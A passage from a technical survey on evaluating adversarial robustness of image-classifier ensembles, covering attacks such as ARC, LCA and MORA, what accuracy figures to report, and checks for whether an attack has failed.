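Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that PGD on the averaged loss is inconsistent, meaning it can miss every successful perturbation of an image that all members classify correctly. Their proof uses two members with opposite weights, $w$ and $-w$, and the same constant. If the attack starts where the two scores are equal, the gradients cancel and PGD never moves. Almost any random start would break this tie, so the proof alone shows a weaker defect than the example with the diagonal.

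The same thing can happen in the maximum norm. Suppose two heads have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), both scores again start at 1, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.6. Lowering the first pixel value lowers both scores, but changing the second lowers one score and raises the other. When PGD starts from the unaltered image, the second entry of the averaged gradient is exactly zero, so PGD stops at a change of (−0.6, 0), with both scores at 0.4.

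If the second pixel value starts slightly above its original, the second head has the lower score and the larger gradient. PGD then raises the value to its limit and fools the second head, whose score falls to −0.2. If the value starts slightly below its original, PGD fools the first head in the same way. The summed loss is higher at these corners (1.11) than at the stalling point (1.03), so the objective is sound and the stall came from the starting point.

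An evaluator can tell the two failures apart by adding random restarts. If accuracy falls sharply, the attack was stalling. If accuracy hardly changes, the objective may be at fault or the defence may be robust, so the next step is to try an attack with a different objective.

### The ARC algorithm

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the members one at a time and judges each move by the exact expected accuracy. For linear members it works as follows:

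1. Sort the members by their probability of being drawn, highest first, and start with $\delta = 0$.
2. For the next member, find the unit direction $g$ that lowers its score for the true class fastest, and the distance $\zeta$ from the original image to its decision boundary.
3. Form a candidate by adding a multiple of $g$ to the current perturbation and rescaling the result to length epsilon: $\hat\delta = \epsilon\,(\delta + \beta g)/\|\delta + \beta g\|$.
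4. Compute the expected accuracy under $\hat\delta$, and keep the candidate if the accuracy has not risen.
5. Go on to the next member, until each has had one turn.

The multiplier $\beta$ does most of the work. If the boundary is within reach ($\zeta < \epsilon$), ARC sets

$$\beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon - \zeta}\left|\frac{y\, w_i \cdot \delta}{\|w_i\|_q} + \zeta\right| + \rho$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the attacker's norm (the Euclidean norm is its own dual), and $\rho$ is a small positive number, set to 0.05 epsilon. This value is large enough for the candidate to fool member $i$ whatever perturbation ARC had before. ARC is therefore consistent for linear members, meaning that if all of them classify the image correctly and some perturbation within epsilon fools at least one, ARC will find such a perturbation.

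In the example with the diagonal, ARC first moves to (−1.2, 0) and fools the first head. For the second head, $\zeta = 1$ and $\beta = 6.06$ give the candidate (−0.23, −1.18). This candidate fools the second head, but the first head is correct again, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%. ARC accepts the tie and ends with the best possible result for the attack.

Neural networks are not linear, so ARC repeats the procedure over many rounds with a linear approximation of each network. For each rival class, it divides the gap between the top score and the rival's score by the length of the gradient of that gap. The smallest ratio is the estimated distance to the nearest boundary. Within a round, ARC goes through the networks one at a time to build a local perturbation of limited size, then adds it to the main perturbation and projects the sum back to within epsilon. It keeps the result only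 if expected accuracy has not risen.

Checking every rival class is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag checked only the four rivals with the highest scores. That cut the run time from 50 minutes to under four and changed the measured accuracy from 17.32% to 17.45%.

### What happened to boosted adversarial training

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles and chose the draw probabilities that did best against the averaged-loss attack, which gave the first network a probability of about 0.9. They then ran ARC on the same ensembles. The table shows the ensembles' robust accuracies in the maximum norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

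| Dataset | Epsilon | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | BAT, averaged-loss PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, BAT's apparent gain of 15 points over a single adversarially trained network became a loss of 5 when ARC attacked the ensemble and PGD attacked the single network. In the same comparison on four other architectures, gains of 9 to 12 points became losses of 3 to 6. When ARC attacked both the ensemble and the single network, the CIFAR-10 loss shrank to 1.7 points.

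A cruder attack would have exposed the problem. The second CIFAR-10 network had 0.00% accuracy against PGD aimed at it, and the first had 45.66%. Suppose the attacker runs PGD on each network separately and keeps the more damaging perturbation for each image. On the 54.34% of images where the first network fails, the expected accuracy is at most 0.1, the probability of drawing the second. On the rest, the attacker fools the second network and leaves at most 0.9. The overall figure is at most

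$$0.5434 \times 0.1 + 0.4566 \times 0.9 = 46.5\%$$

That is within a point of the single network's accuracy, and almost 15 points below the result of the averaged-loss attack.

The averaged loss probably fell short because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Making the fragile second network more confident in a wrong answer keeps raising the average, even though the network is already fooled. If its loss goes from 5 to 25, the weighted average rises by 2. If the first network's loss goes from 0.5 to 1, which may be enough to change its answer, the average rises by only 0.45. Dbouk and Shanbhag's other tests support this explanation. When the first network had a probability of 0.8 or more, ordinary PGD on that network alone did more damage than any attack on averaged losses or scores.

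Restarts did not help either. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the averaged-loss attack was 62.95% with a random start and ten restarts, slightly higher than the 61.10% without them. The attack keeps the perturbation with the highest loss across restarts, but here a higher loss did not mean more errors. This suggests that the attack was weak because its objective was faulty, as in the diagonal example, and not because it stalled.

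ARC can miss perturbations too, and on SVHN it missed some that simple attacks on the separate networks find. In the SVHN row, the ensemble appears three points more robust than the single network when ARC attacks both. But the second SVHN network also had 0.00% accuracy under attack, so the calculation above applies, with 49.01% for the first network. It gives the ensemble an expected accuracy of at most 49.2%, below the 52.01% that ARC measured.

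The draw probabilities were another warning sign. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) prove that if one rule for drawing between two members is uniquely best, it either draws them evenly or always uses the same one. A search that settles on 0.9 to 0.1 as the single best choice therefore indicates that the attack is too weak. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time. Zhang and colleagues independently broke BAT in 2022.

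### Ensembles trained for diversity

Most diversity mechanisms were designed for deterministic ensembles, but drawing one member at random for each prediction turns such an ensemble into a randomised defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag did this with three networks trained by DVERGE, which trains each network to resist the features that fool the others. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images computed against another network, but none of those computed against itself. At 8/255, the randomised ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged-loss attack, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but 14.88% under ARC.

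With three equally likely members, any image that does not fool all three has an expected accuracy of at least one third. The average accuracy of 14.88% therefore means that a single perturbation fools all three networks on at least 55% of the images. So images that fool every member can be common even when attacks rarely transfer between members. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found ARC far stronger than the averaged-loss attack on ensembles trained with TRS, which penalises similar gradients, and somewhat stronger on ADP ensembles.

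ARC is not always the stronger attack. In the two-head example, raising the Euclidean budget from 1.2 to 1.45 lets the diagonal point fool both heads, with scores of −0.03. PGD on the averaged loss finds this point and reduces expected accuracy to 0%. ARC fools the first head, but then moves so far towards the second that the first classifies correctly again, leaving expected accuracy at 50%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed the lattice climber attack (LCA) to cover both situations. It keeps a pool of members that the current perturbation already fools. At each stage it adds one more member and runs PGD on the whole pool, starting from the current perturbation. The loss for each member is

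$$\max\big(0,\; s_y - s_c\big)$$

where $s_y$ is the member's score for the true class and $s_c$ is its highest score for any other class. This loss is zero once the member is wrong, so the attack gains nothing by making it more confidently wrong. If the new perturbation lowers the expected accuracy, LCA keeps it. Otherwise it returns to the previous one, and in either case it updates the pool to match.

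In the example, LCA fools the first head and then tries to fool both. It cannot do this with a budget of 1.2, so it keeps the perturbation that fools the first head.

| Attack | Expected accuracy, budget 1.2 | Expected accuracy, budget 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the averaged loss | 100% | 0% |
| ARC | 50% | 50% |
| LCA | 50% | 0% |
| Best possible | 50% | 0% |

For linear members and two classes, LCA always ends with a set of fooled members that no single perturbation could enlarge, though a different set might carry more probability. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) both show that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard even for linear members. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets of members. A small defence with ten heads has only 1,023 non-empty sets, so an evaluator could attack each in turn. For neural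 networks, no attack comes with a guarantee, because PGD may miss a perturbation that fools a given set.

The next table gives some of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 0.03. To avoid favouring LCA, they allowed it 50 iterations per stage, while ARC had up to 200 iterations and the averaged-loss attack had up to 500, with five restarts.

| Training method and number of networks | Unaltered images | Averaged-loss PGD | ARC | LCA |
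|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 89.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL, 3 | 87.1% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL, 8 | 89.7% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 89.8% | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial training, 3 | 77.3% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 3 | 81.7% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 41.0% |

In the four rows without adversarial training, the strongest attack leaves less than 4% accuracy. Some other ensembles of this kind did better in the same tests, but the best, eight DVERGE networks, kept only 15.0%. The choice of attack matters a lot against GAL, which penalises aligned gradients: LCA is by far the strongest attack on three GAL networks and the weakest on eight. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that the eight networks have different gradients locally but can still all be fooled within epsilon, so an attack on all of them at once succeeds if it runs for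 long enough.

The last two rows show that adding diversity to adversarial training through DVERGE raises accuracy on unaltered images by 4.4 points but lowers robustness under LCA by 1.4 points.

An evaluator should therefore run ARC, LCA, PGD on each member separately, and PGD on the averaged loss with random starts, then keep the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy for each image. LCA needs the most computation because the number of gradients it computes grows with the square of the number of members. With ten members, each LCA iteration can take up to 55 gradients, compared with ten for the averaged loss.

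### What to report

The main reported result should be expected accuracy over the random choice of head. The evaluator runs every head on each attacked image, adds up the selection probabilities of the heads that classify it correctly, and averages these sums over the test set. This requires no sampling, so the result does not depend on which heads the defence drew during the test.

Expected accuracy measures the defence against a single try. Many real attackers can resubmit an image, and the defence draws a member at random each time. If the probability of drawing a member that the perturbation fools is $r$, the defence answers correctly $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-r)^k$. A perturbation that fools only one of ten heads succeeds at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. For the CIFAR-10 BAT ensemble, the simple attack on separate networks leaves at most 46.5% accuracy after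 one try and about 16% after ten. Reports should give accuracy after a stated number of tries, such as ten.

Some evaluators allow retries without reporting them. An attacker gets several tries if the evaluator runs several attacks, lets the defence draw a new head for each, and counts the image as broken when any attack succeeds. The resulting accuracy is lower than the expected accuracy and not comparable with it.

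A third useful figure is the share of images on which every head survives the same perturbation. This share can differ even when an attack succeeds equally often. For example, consider two defences that each have ten equally likely heads. In the first, the attack fools five heads on every image. In the second, it fools all ten heads on half the images and none on the other half. The attack succeeds half the time against both, but the share of images on which every head survives is zero for the first defence and half for the second.

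| | Five heads fooled on every image | All heads fooled on half the images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after ten tries | 0.1% | 50% |
| Images on which every head survives | 0% | 50% |

The first defence depends entirely on keeping the draw secret, and an attacker can defeat it by retrying. In the second, the draw makes no difference, because the surviving images would survive whichever head was drawn. An attacker with unlimited tries needs to fool only one head, so evaluators should measure the share of images that survive on every head, using attacks aimed at each head separately and at all of them together.

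*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that answers with a random subset of its classifiers, and evaluates it by how many queries an attacker needs to find a successful input. The attacker sees only the predicted labels, and the tests use synthetic data. A higher query count means that the random answers slow such an attacker's search, but an attacker who has the weights can search offline without querying the defence.

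## Attacking a defence that combines the outputs of its heads

Defences such as ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE combine the outputs of all their members, so the same image always gets the same answer. The attacker can therefore check every perturbation against the real defence without guessing which member will be used. The gradient is the difficult part, because the aggregation rule determines how much each member contributes to it.

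Let $z^m$ be the logits (class scores) of member $m$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p^m_c = e^{z^m_c} / \sum_j e^{z^m_j}$. The three common ways to combine the members' outputs are to average the logits, average the probabilities, or let each member vote for its top class. A member's margin is its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so a member with a negative margin is wrong.

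### What each rule does to the gradient

With averaged logits and $M$ members, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \sum_c (\bar p_c - y_c)\, \nabla_x z^m_c$$

where $\bar p$ is the softmax of the average logits and $y_c$ again marks the true class. The coefficients are the same for every member, so the attack does not lose sight of a member just because that member is confident. The gradient fades only when the combined prediction is nearly certain, and a loss built on the margin avoids that.

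Averaging the logits of linear heads on a shared backbone, like DIO's, removes their diversity, because the average of linear heads is a single linear head with their average weights. The defence is then an ordinary single-head network, and AutoAttack needs no adaptation.

Averaged probabilities behave differently. If $L_m = -\log p^m_y$ is the loss of member $m$ alone, the gradient of the combined loss is

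$$\nabla_x L = \sum_m \frac{p^m_y}{\sum_j p^j_y}\, \nabla_x L_m$$

When a member is confidently right, the gradient of its own loss, $\nabla_x L_m$, is almost zero because it shrinks in proportion to $1 - p^m_y$. Suppose there are two classes and three members with margins of 9, 9 and 0. The third member's margin has about 2,000 times as much influence on the gradient as either of the others. PGD's steps therefore mainly target the third member, but fooling it completely still leaves the average probability of the true class at 0.67.

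*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) finds the same weakening factor, $p(1-p)$, when attackers average probabilities to build transfer attacks. Rounding can also reduce a confident member's gradient to exactly zero, as in a single network.

The usual remedy is to attack the logits instead. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced a weighted average of logits as a target for transfer attacks, and an attacker can use the same average in place of averaged probabilities. To test an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities, *Strength in Numbers* (2018) runs PGD on the members' logit margins, doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

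But the substitute is a different function from the defence, and attacking it does not always help. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), attacking averaged logits worked better than the original attack on one type of random network but not on a Bayesian neural network, whose output is an average of probabilities.

Votes have no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores almost never changes a vote. The attacker can replace each vote with the softened vote $\mathrm{softmax}(z^m/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature approximates the vote closely but flattens the gradient again. For two classes and a margin of 2, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.25 at $\tau = 10$.

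Diversity also makes the attack harder because the members' gradients partly cancel. The average of eight orthogonal unit gradients has length 0.35. Five unit gradients at GAL's limit, with pairwise cosines of −0.25, sum to zero. If the defence averages logits and the margin gradients cancel, no small step lowers the combined margin, so the defence does resist attack, but only close to that image. Under the other two rules, the attacker can avoid the cancellation by concentrating on enough members to change the answer.

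### A confident minority can decide the answer

An attacker can defeat a defence that averages its members' logits by fooling only a minority of them, although designers often assume that it must fool most. Suppose there are two classes and three members, and two members are right by a margin of 1 while the third is wrong by a margin of 5. The average margin is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so the defence gives the wrong answer.

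| Members' margins | Average margin | Average probability of true class | Votes for true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −5 | −1.00 (wrong) | 0.49 (wrong) | 2 of 3 (right) |
| 2, 2, −5 | −0.33 (wrong) | 0.59 (right) | 2 of 3 (right) |
| −0.5, −0.5, 5 | 1.33 (right) | 0.58 (right) | 1 of 3 (wrong) |

Averaging logits puts no limit on one member's influence. Averaging probabilities limits it, so in this setting two members with margins above 1.1 outweigh a third however wrong it is. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which one confidently correct member outweighs two that are narrowly wrong.

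To defeat a vote, an attacker must fool several members and get enough of them to agree on the same wrong class. If three of five members are wrong but each names a different class, the true class still wins with two votes. The attacker should therefore target each wrong class in turn.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of members if they fail independently. If each member fails 30% of the time, a majority vote would fail 22% of the time with three members and 10% with nine. Independent failures are plausible when the attacker computes images against some other model, but not when the attacker computes them against all the members together.

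### How MORA weights the members

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed an attack for all three rules. It gives each member a weight based on how much the ensemble's margin changes when that member's margin changes. If $k^E$ is the margin of the combined output and $k^m$ that of member $m$, the weight is $\lambda^m = \partial k^E / \partial k^m$. For softened votes, Yu and colleagues use the closed form

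$$\lambda^m = \mathbf{1}\{k^m > 0\} \cdot \frac{1}{\tau M}\, s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z^m/\tau)$$

where $r$ is the member's highest-scoring wrong class. The indicator drops members that are already wrong. Averaged probabilities use the same formula, because they are softened votes with a temperature of 1.

For example, with two classes, $\tau = 1$ and three members with margins of 0.5, 3 and −2, the weights are 0.157, 0.030 and 0, so the attack concentrates on the member closest to changing its answer. At $\tau = 5$ the first two weights become 0.033 and 0.031, so the weighting mainly drops the fooled member. Yu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 where they define the softened vote, but report using 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes in their experiments. An evaluator should try several temperatures.

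For averaged logits, the derivative is $1/M$ for every member. MORA still drops the fooled ones, which is questionable under this rule because pushing a fooled member further can outweigh the rest, as in the minority example. The loss partly makes up for this by including the ensemble's own output $z^E$:

$$L = L_{ce}\Big(\beta\, N\big(\textstyle\sum_m \lambda^m z^m\big) + (1-\beta)\, N(z^E),\; y\Big), \qquad N(z) = \frac{z}{z_y - z_r}$$

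$N$ divides a set of scores by their margin, so the margin becomes 1 and the cross-entropy cannot saturate. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient, and sets $N$ to zero if the margin is not positive. $\beta$ balances the weighted member logits against the ensemble's output.

Each run then works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the image.
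2. Compute the members' logits, the combined output and the weights, and stop if the combined output is wrong.
3. Take a signed gradient step of size $\epsilon(1 + \cos(\pi i / I))$ at step $i$ of $I$. The size starts at twice epsilon, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shrinks towards zero.
4. Blend the step with the previous movement, giving the new direction a weight of 0.75, and project the result back within epsilon.

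The basic version takes 100 steps at each of five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The full version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, for 1,400 steps in total. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the full version took at most 2.8 hours with one GPU.

Other attacks choose the weights differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, solve

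$$\min_\delta \max_w \; \sum_i w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - \mathbf{1}/M\|^2$$

where $F_i$ falls as the attack on member $i$ succeeds, and the non-negative weights $w_i$ sum to 1. The inner maximisation favours the member that is hardest to fool, and a large $\gamma$ keeps the weights nearly equal. This suits an attacker who must fool every member, whereas MORA favours easy members because it needs to change only the combined answer.

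Blending the models' gradients can strengthen an attack even when the weights are set by hand. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) pairs a transformer with a convolutional network and selects one at random. Attacks transfer poorly between these two architectures. On ImageNet, an attack on the transformer alone would succeed about 63% of the time on average, while an attack that blends both gradients, with an extra term for the transformer's attention, succeeded 91.8% of the time.

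### What MORA found

Yu and colleagues attacked ADP, DVERGE, GAL and TRS networks. They trained the TRS networks themselves and used the other methods' networks as released by their designers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of eight members. The PGD attack used 500 steps, split over five random starts.

| Defence | Aggregation rule | PGD, epsilon 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 | Full MORA, 0.01 | Full MORA, 0.02 |
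|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% | 0.00% |
| ADP | Votes | 12.53% | 9.21% | 1.65% | 0.00% |
| ADP | Logits | 3.57% | 2.05% | 1.93% | 0.00% |
| GAL | Probabilities | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% | 2.97% |
| GAL | Votes | 49.56% | 31.39% | 20.16% | 1.90% |
| GAL | Logits | 53.67% | 30.89% | 30.66% | 3.41% |
| DVERGE | Probabilities | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% | 16.94% |
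| DVERGE | Votes | 53.72% | 50.04% | 46.10% | 11.47% |
| DVERGE | Logits | 60.95% | 60.52% | 60.49% | 23.31% |
| TRS | Probabilities | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% | 0.97% |
| TRS | Votes | 14.57% | 11.85% | 10.69% | 0.68% |
| TRS | Logits | 19.20% | 18.27% | 18.17% | 1.42% |

Most of the apparent protection disappears by epsilon 0.02. At that value, accuracy was at most 2% in 27 of 36 cases, which cover ensembles of three, five and eight members under all three rules. DVERGE is the main exception, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to its use of adversarial images in training. At epsilon 0.03, slightly below the usual budget of 8/255, every ensemble in this group fell below 5% accuracy.

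The choice of attack matters much more when an ensemble averages probabilities or takes votes than when it averages logits. In all 12 ensembles that averaged logits, AutoAttack came within one percentage point of the full MORA attack at 0.01. Averaging logits was also generally the most robust rule, although the designers had all used probabilities. A likely reason is that a member that is confidently right can outweigh others that are narrowly wrong.

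An attacker could defeat the eight-member ensembles by fooling as few as two members when logits were averaged, and three when probabilities were averaged. Voting required fooling at least four but was the least robust rule in most comparisons, so the number of members an attacker must fool is a poor guide to robustness.

The evidence on CIFAR-100 is narrower because it comes from one three-member defence, PDD+DEG, which also penalises aligned gradients. With averaged probabilities and epsilon 0.01, its accuracy was 22.77% in the original evaluation, 9.19% under AutoAttack and 0.62% under MORA. Accuracy under MORA was also below 1% with the other two combination rules.

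Yu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at epsilon 0.03. When the ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, accuracy under MORA was at most 0.1 points lower than under AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack fell from 42.65% with three members to 39.35% with eight, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.78% to 86.69%. They conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but the figures also fit the familiar trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

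### Which parts of the attack did the work

Yu and colleagues added MORA's components to PGD one at a time. For the eight-member GAL ensemble at epsilon 0.01, robust accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack after each addition | Probabilities | Votes | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with fixed steps | 54.60% | 51.37% | 54.64% |
| Momentum | 53.39% | 49.56% | 53.67% |
| Stopping at the first success | 50.53% | 44.92% | 50.68% |
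| Shrinking steps | 37.17% | 29.36% | 31.37% |
| Members' logits in the loss | 30.51% | 27.90% | 31.25% |
| Dividing by the margin | 29.71% | 29.27% | 31.28% |
| Weighting the members | 28.50% | 21.62% | 31.57% |
| Targeting each wrong class | 27.44% | 20.16% | 30.66% |

Changing the step schedule causes the largest single drop in accuracy, and this change is not specific to ensembles. Much of GAL's apparent robustness was therefore due to poorly tuned PGD. Access to the members' logits helps the attack most when the defence averages probabilities, as expected from the saturation argument. This access helped more than any other addition against the three-member DVERGE ensemble, lowering accuracy from 38.09% to 28.51%.

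Weighting the members, the feature that gives MORA its name, helps mainly against ensembles that vote. There it removed 7.7 points from the GAL ensemble and 7.1 from the eight-member DVERGE ensemble, but it made almost no difference under averaged logits. These reductions depend partly on the order in which the attack's components were added, since a later component can remove only what the earlier ones left.

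### Breaking ADP with ordinary tools

A simpler attack broke ADP two years before MORA. Tramèr and colleagues noticed several oddities in ADP's original evaluation. At epsilon 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%. The long list of attacks gave little extra assurance because three of them (PGD, the basic iterative method and a version with momentum) were nearly the same. The basic iterative method also lowered accuracy more than PGD did, although the only difference between them is that PGD starts from a random point.

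The step settings probably explain this last oddity. All three attacks took ten steps of one tenth of epsilon, so they could move a pixel value by at most epsilon in total. That is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted region from the original image, but an attack that starts from a random point may need to move a pixel value by up to twice epsilon.

Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' released networks and evaluation code, and strengthened the attack in stages at epsilon 0.01:

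| Change to the attack | ADP's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that it had converged. Brendel and Bethge's attack instead starts from a heavily perturbed image that the defence already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of these changes used the fact that ADP has several members.

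Attacking other ensembles required a different loss. For the defence based on error-correcting codes, Tramèr and colleagues removed a chain of sigmoid and logarithm operations that made the gradient numerically unstable, and switched to a margin loss. This reduced accuracy to below 20%, and targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starts reduced it to below 5%. EMPIR uses a majority vote, which they replaced with averaged probabilities. They knew this substitute was imperfect, because two members can win a vote while the third is confident in another class, but 100 steps of PGD on it were enough to break the defence.

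### Ensembles from 2025 and 2026

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train ensembles on adversarial images and give more weight to images on which the other members disagree. Their method averages the members' probabilities and reaches 59.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at epsilon 0.031, and 51.75% under AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained versions of ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE score between 34.70% and 44.27% under AutoAttack. They did not report an attack that reweights the members. The results for adversarially trained DVERGE suggest that such an attack might lower the AutoAttack figures only slightly, but the training methods differ, so the attack is worth running.

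The evidence for E-SMAD is much weaker. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains three networks to imitate a teacher network's softened predictions, with different temperatures for different classes, and averages their logits. The paper's attacks take ten steps, each one tenth of epsilon, the same settings that had made ADP look more robust than it was. At epsilon 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method succeeded on 40.5% of images and PGD on 88.7%.

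The 48-point gap from changing the starting point suggests that the gradient at the original image is uninformative. The effect of temperature suggests the same. When Naseem and colleagues raised the temperatures from a range of 2–11 to 20–29, the success rate of the basic iterative method fell from 99.6% to 40.5%. Training at high temperatures tends to produce very large logits, which saturate the cross-entropy at prediction time. Dividing the logits by a constant or using a margin loss would test this explanation.

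*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) finds that using a set of 17 attacks instead of one strong attack changes the measured robustness of the top CIFAR-10 defences by less than one point. A large disagreement between strong attacks is therefore a warning sign.

Some recent designs mix several rules. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues add up the probabilities of a random subset of members, so an attacker must average over subsets as well as deal with saturation. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) describes a defence that routes each image to one of several sub-models. Its tests keep the original route fixed during the attack and, according to the paper, do not certify robustness against an adaptive attack on the whole system. A stronger test would recompute the route after every step, since a perturbation may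 succeed by changing the route.

### What to try first

The table gives a starting point for attacking each inference rule it lists. Rules outside the table, such as CrossMax, need their own substitute for computing gradients. Whichever substitute the attacker uses, they must use the real rule to check whether the attack succeeded. Every attack should use shrinking step sizes and several restarts, and continue until more steps no longer help.

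| Inference rule | Loss | Substitute for the rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member at random | Each member's margin, stopping at zero | None | Selection probabilities, over a growing pool of members as in LCA |
| Average of logits | Margin of the average, or AutoAttack's score-gap loss | None | Equal, including members already fooled |
| Average of probabilities | Cross-entropy on logits divided by their margin | Average of logits, then a mix with the real output | MORA's, at several temperatures |
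| Majority vote | The same loss, aimed at each wrong class in turn | Softened votes, then averaged probabilities | MORA's, dropping fooled members |
| Unanimous agreement, rejecting other images | Margin towards one shared wrong class | None | Highest for the hardest member, as in the min-max attack |
| Sum of probabilities over a random subset | Average over subsets of the loss for averaged probabilities | Average of logits within each subset | Probability of each subset |

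## Checking whether the attack failed or the defence succeeded

When a multi-head defence keeps 50% accuracy under an attack designed for it, the defence may be robust on the images it still classifies correctly, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples for them. The checks in the table can expose a weak attack, but passing them all does not prove that the defence is robust. The checks are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least. If a check fails, the evaluator should repair the attack before continuing, because later results mean little if the gradients are wrong.

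| Check | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and noise | About 100 forward passes on each of ten images | Gradients of zero, or a loss that jumps between neighbouring points |
| Plots of the loss surface | About 1,700 forward passes for each 41-by-41 grid | Roughness that remains when one head is fixed |
| More steps and restarts | Doubles with each doubling of the steps | Accuracy keeps falling |
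| Comparison with weaker attacks | One gradient for a single-step attack, up to 5,000 queries for Square Attack | The weaker attack wins |
| Larger epsilon | An unlimited attack on ten images, or a full attack at each epsilon | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| Heads attacked separately | One attack per head | An attack on one head beats the attack on all of them |
| Margin terms attacked separately | About the same as PGD with restarts | Half of the loss works better than the whole |
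| Planted adversarial examples | About 1,000 forward passes, a small classifier to train and one attack per image | The attack misses examples that certainly exist |

### Gradients and noise on ten images

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic tests, each linked to one way a gradient attack can fail and to a fix for it. Two of the tests can be run without an attack, and ten images are enough.

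One of these tests flags an image if the gradient is zero or its computation fails, as happens with a vote or a rounding step. The usual repair keeps the troublesome operation when computing the answer but substitutes the derivative of a smoother function. The other measures how much the loss $L$ varies close to the image:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \left|\frac{L(x) - L(x_i)}{L(x)}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

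The $x_i$ are $s = 100$ random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001, and the test flags an image if $V$ reaches 10%.

Random head selection can trigger this flag even if every head is smooth. Suppose two equally likely heads have losses of 0.5 and 1.0 near an image. If the first evaluation uses the lower-loss head, about half the neighbours will have twice that loss, and $V$ will be about 50%. The evaluator should repeat the test with one head fixed. If the flag disappears, averaging over the heads will remove the noise. If it remains, the head itself has a rough loss surface, and the attack must also average over small shifts of the image. Pintor and colleagues averaged over such shifts to attack a network with discontinuous activation functions. They also used more steps and a corrected PGD implementation, and together these changes reduced the network's accuracy from 67% to 9%.

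ADP passed both tests, yet 100 steps of PGD at epsilon 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A gradient attack needs a smooth loss with non-zero gradients, but it can still fail if it stops too early or follows gradients that don't lead to an adversarial example.

### Plots of the loss surface

A plot of the loss can show why an attack stalls. One axis runs from the original image to the attack's final point, and the other is perpendicular to it. The evaluator computes the loss at each grid point in three ways: with the random draw active, with one head fixed, and averaged over all heads.

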